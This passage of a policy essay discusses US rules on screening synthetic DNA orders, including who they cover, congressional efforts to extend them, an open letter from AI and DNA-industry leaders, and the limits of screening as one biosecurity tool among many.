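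ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that an earlier framework had already made screened purchases a condition of federal funding, before an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in Science, is therefore only partly right to present the new policy as the moment when a voluntary practice became compulsory. The bigger change is that the government will now check suppliers' screening, which suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the old framework. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the institute would get the money to do its part.

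The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and terrorists do not usually have federal research grants. Some suppliers may choose to screen every customer because that is simpler than running two systems. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, but they are not required to. NTI points out that suppliers selling only to private customers have little reason to accept the cost. A later administration could also revise the policy.

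Congress could close the gap, and bills in both chambers would extend screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter of June 2026 that called for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Their support is partly self-interested, because a law would put part of the burden of preventing AI-assisted attacks on DNA manufacturers. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, and they would gain from a rule that also bound competitors who now skip the checks.

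An American screening law would not bind suppliers that sell only in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks it could still spread screening abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Even universal DNA screening would cover only one route to biological weapons. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he used bacteria that his employer already kept. Most past attacks used chemicals, which DNA screening does not cover, and controls on common chemicals can cause harm, as Iraq's restrictions on chlorine may have done. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that DNA screening is necessary but is one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also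 help in a natural epidemic.
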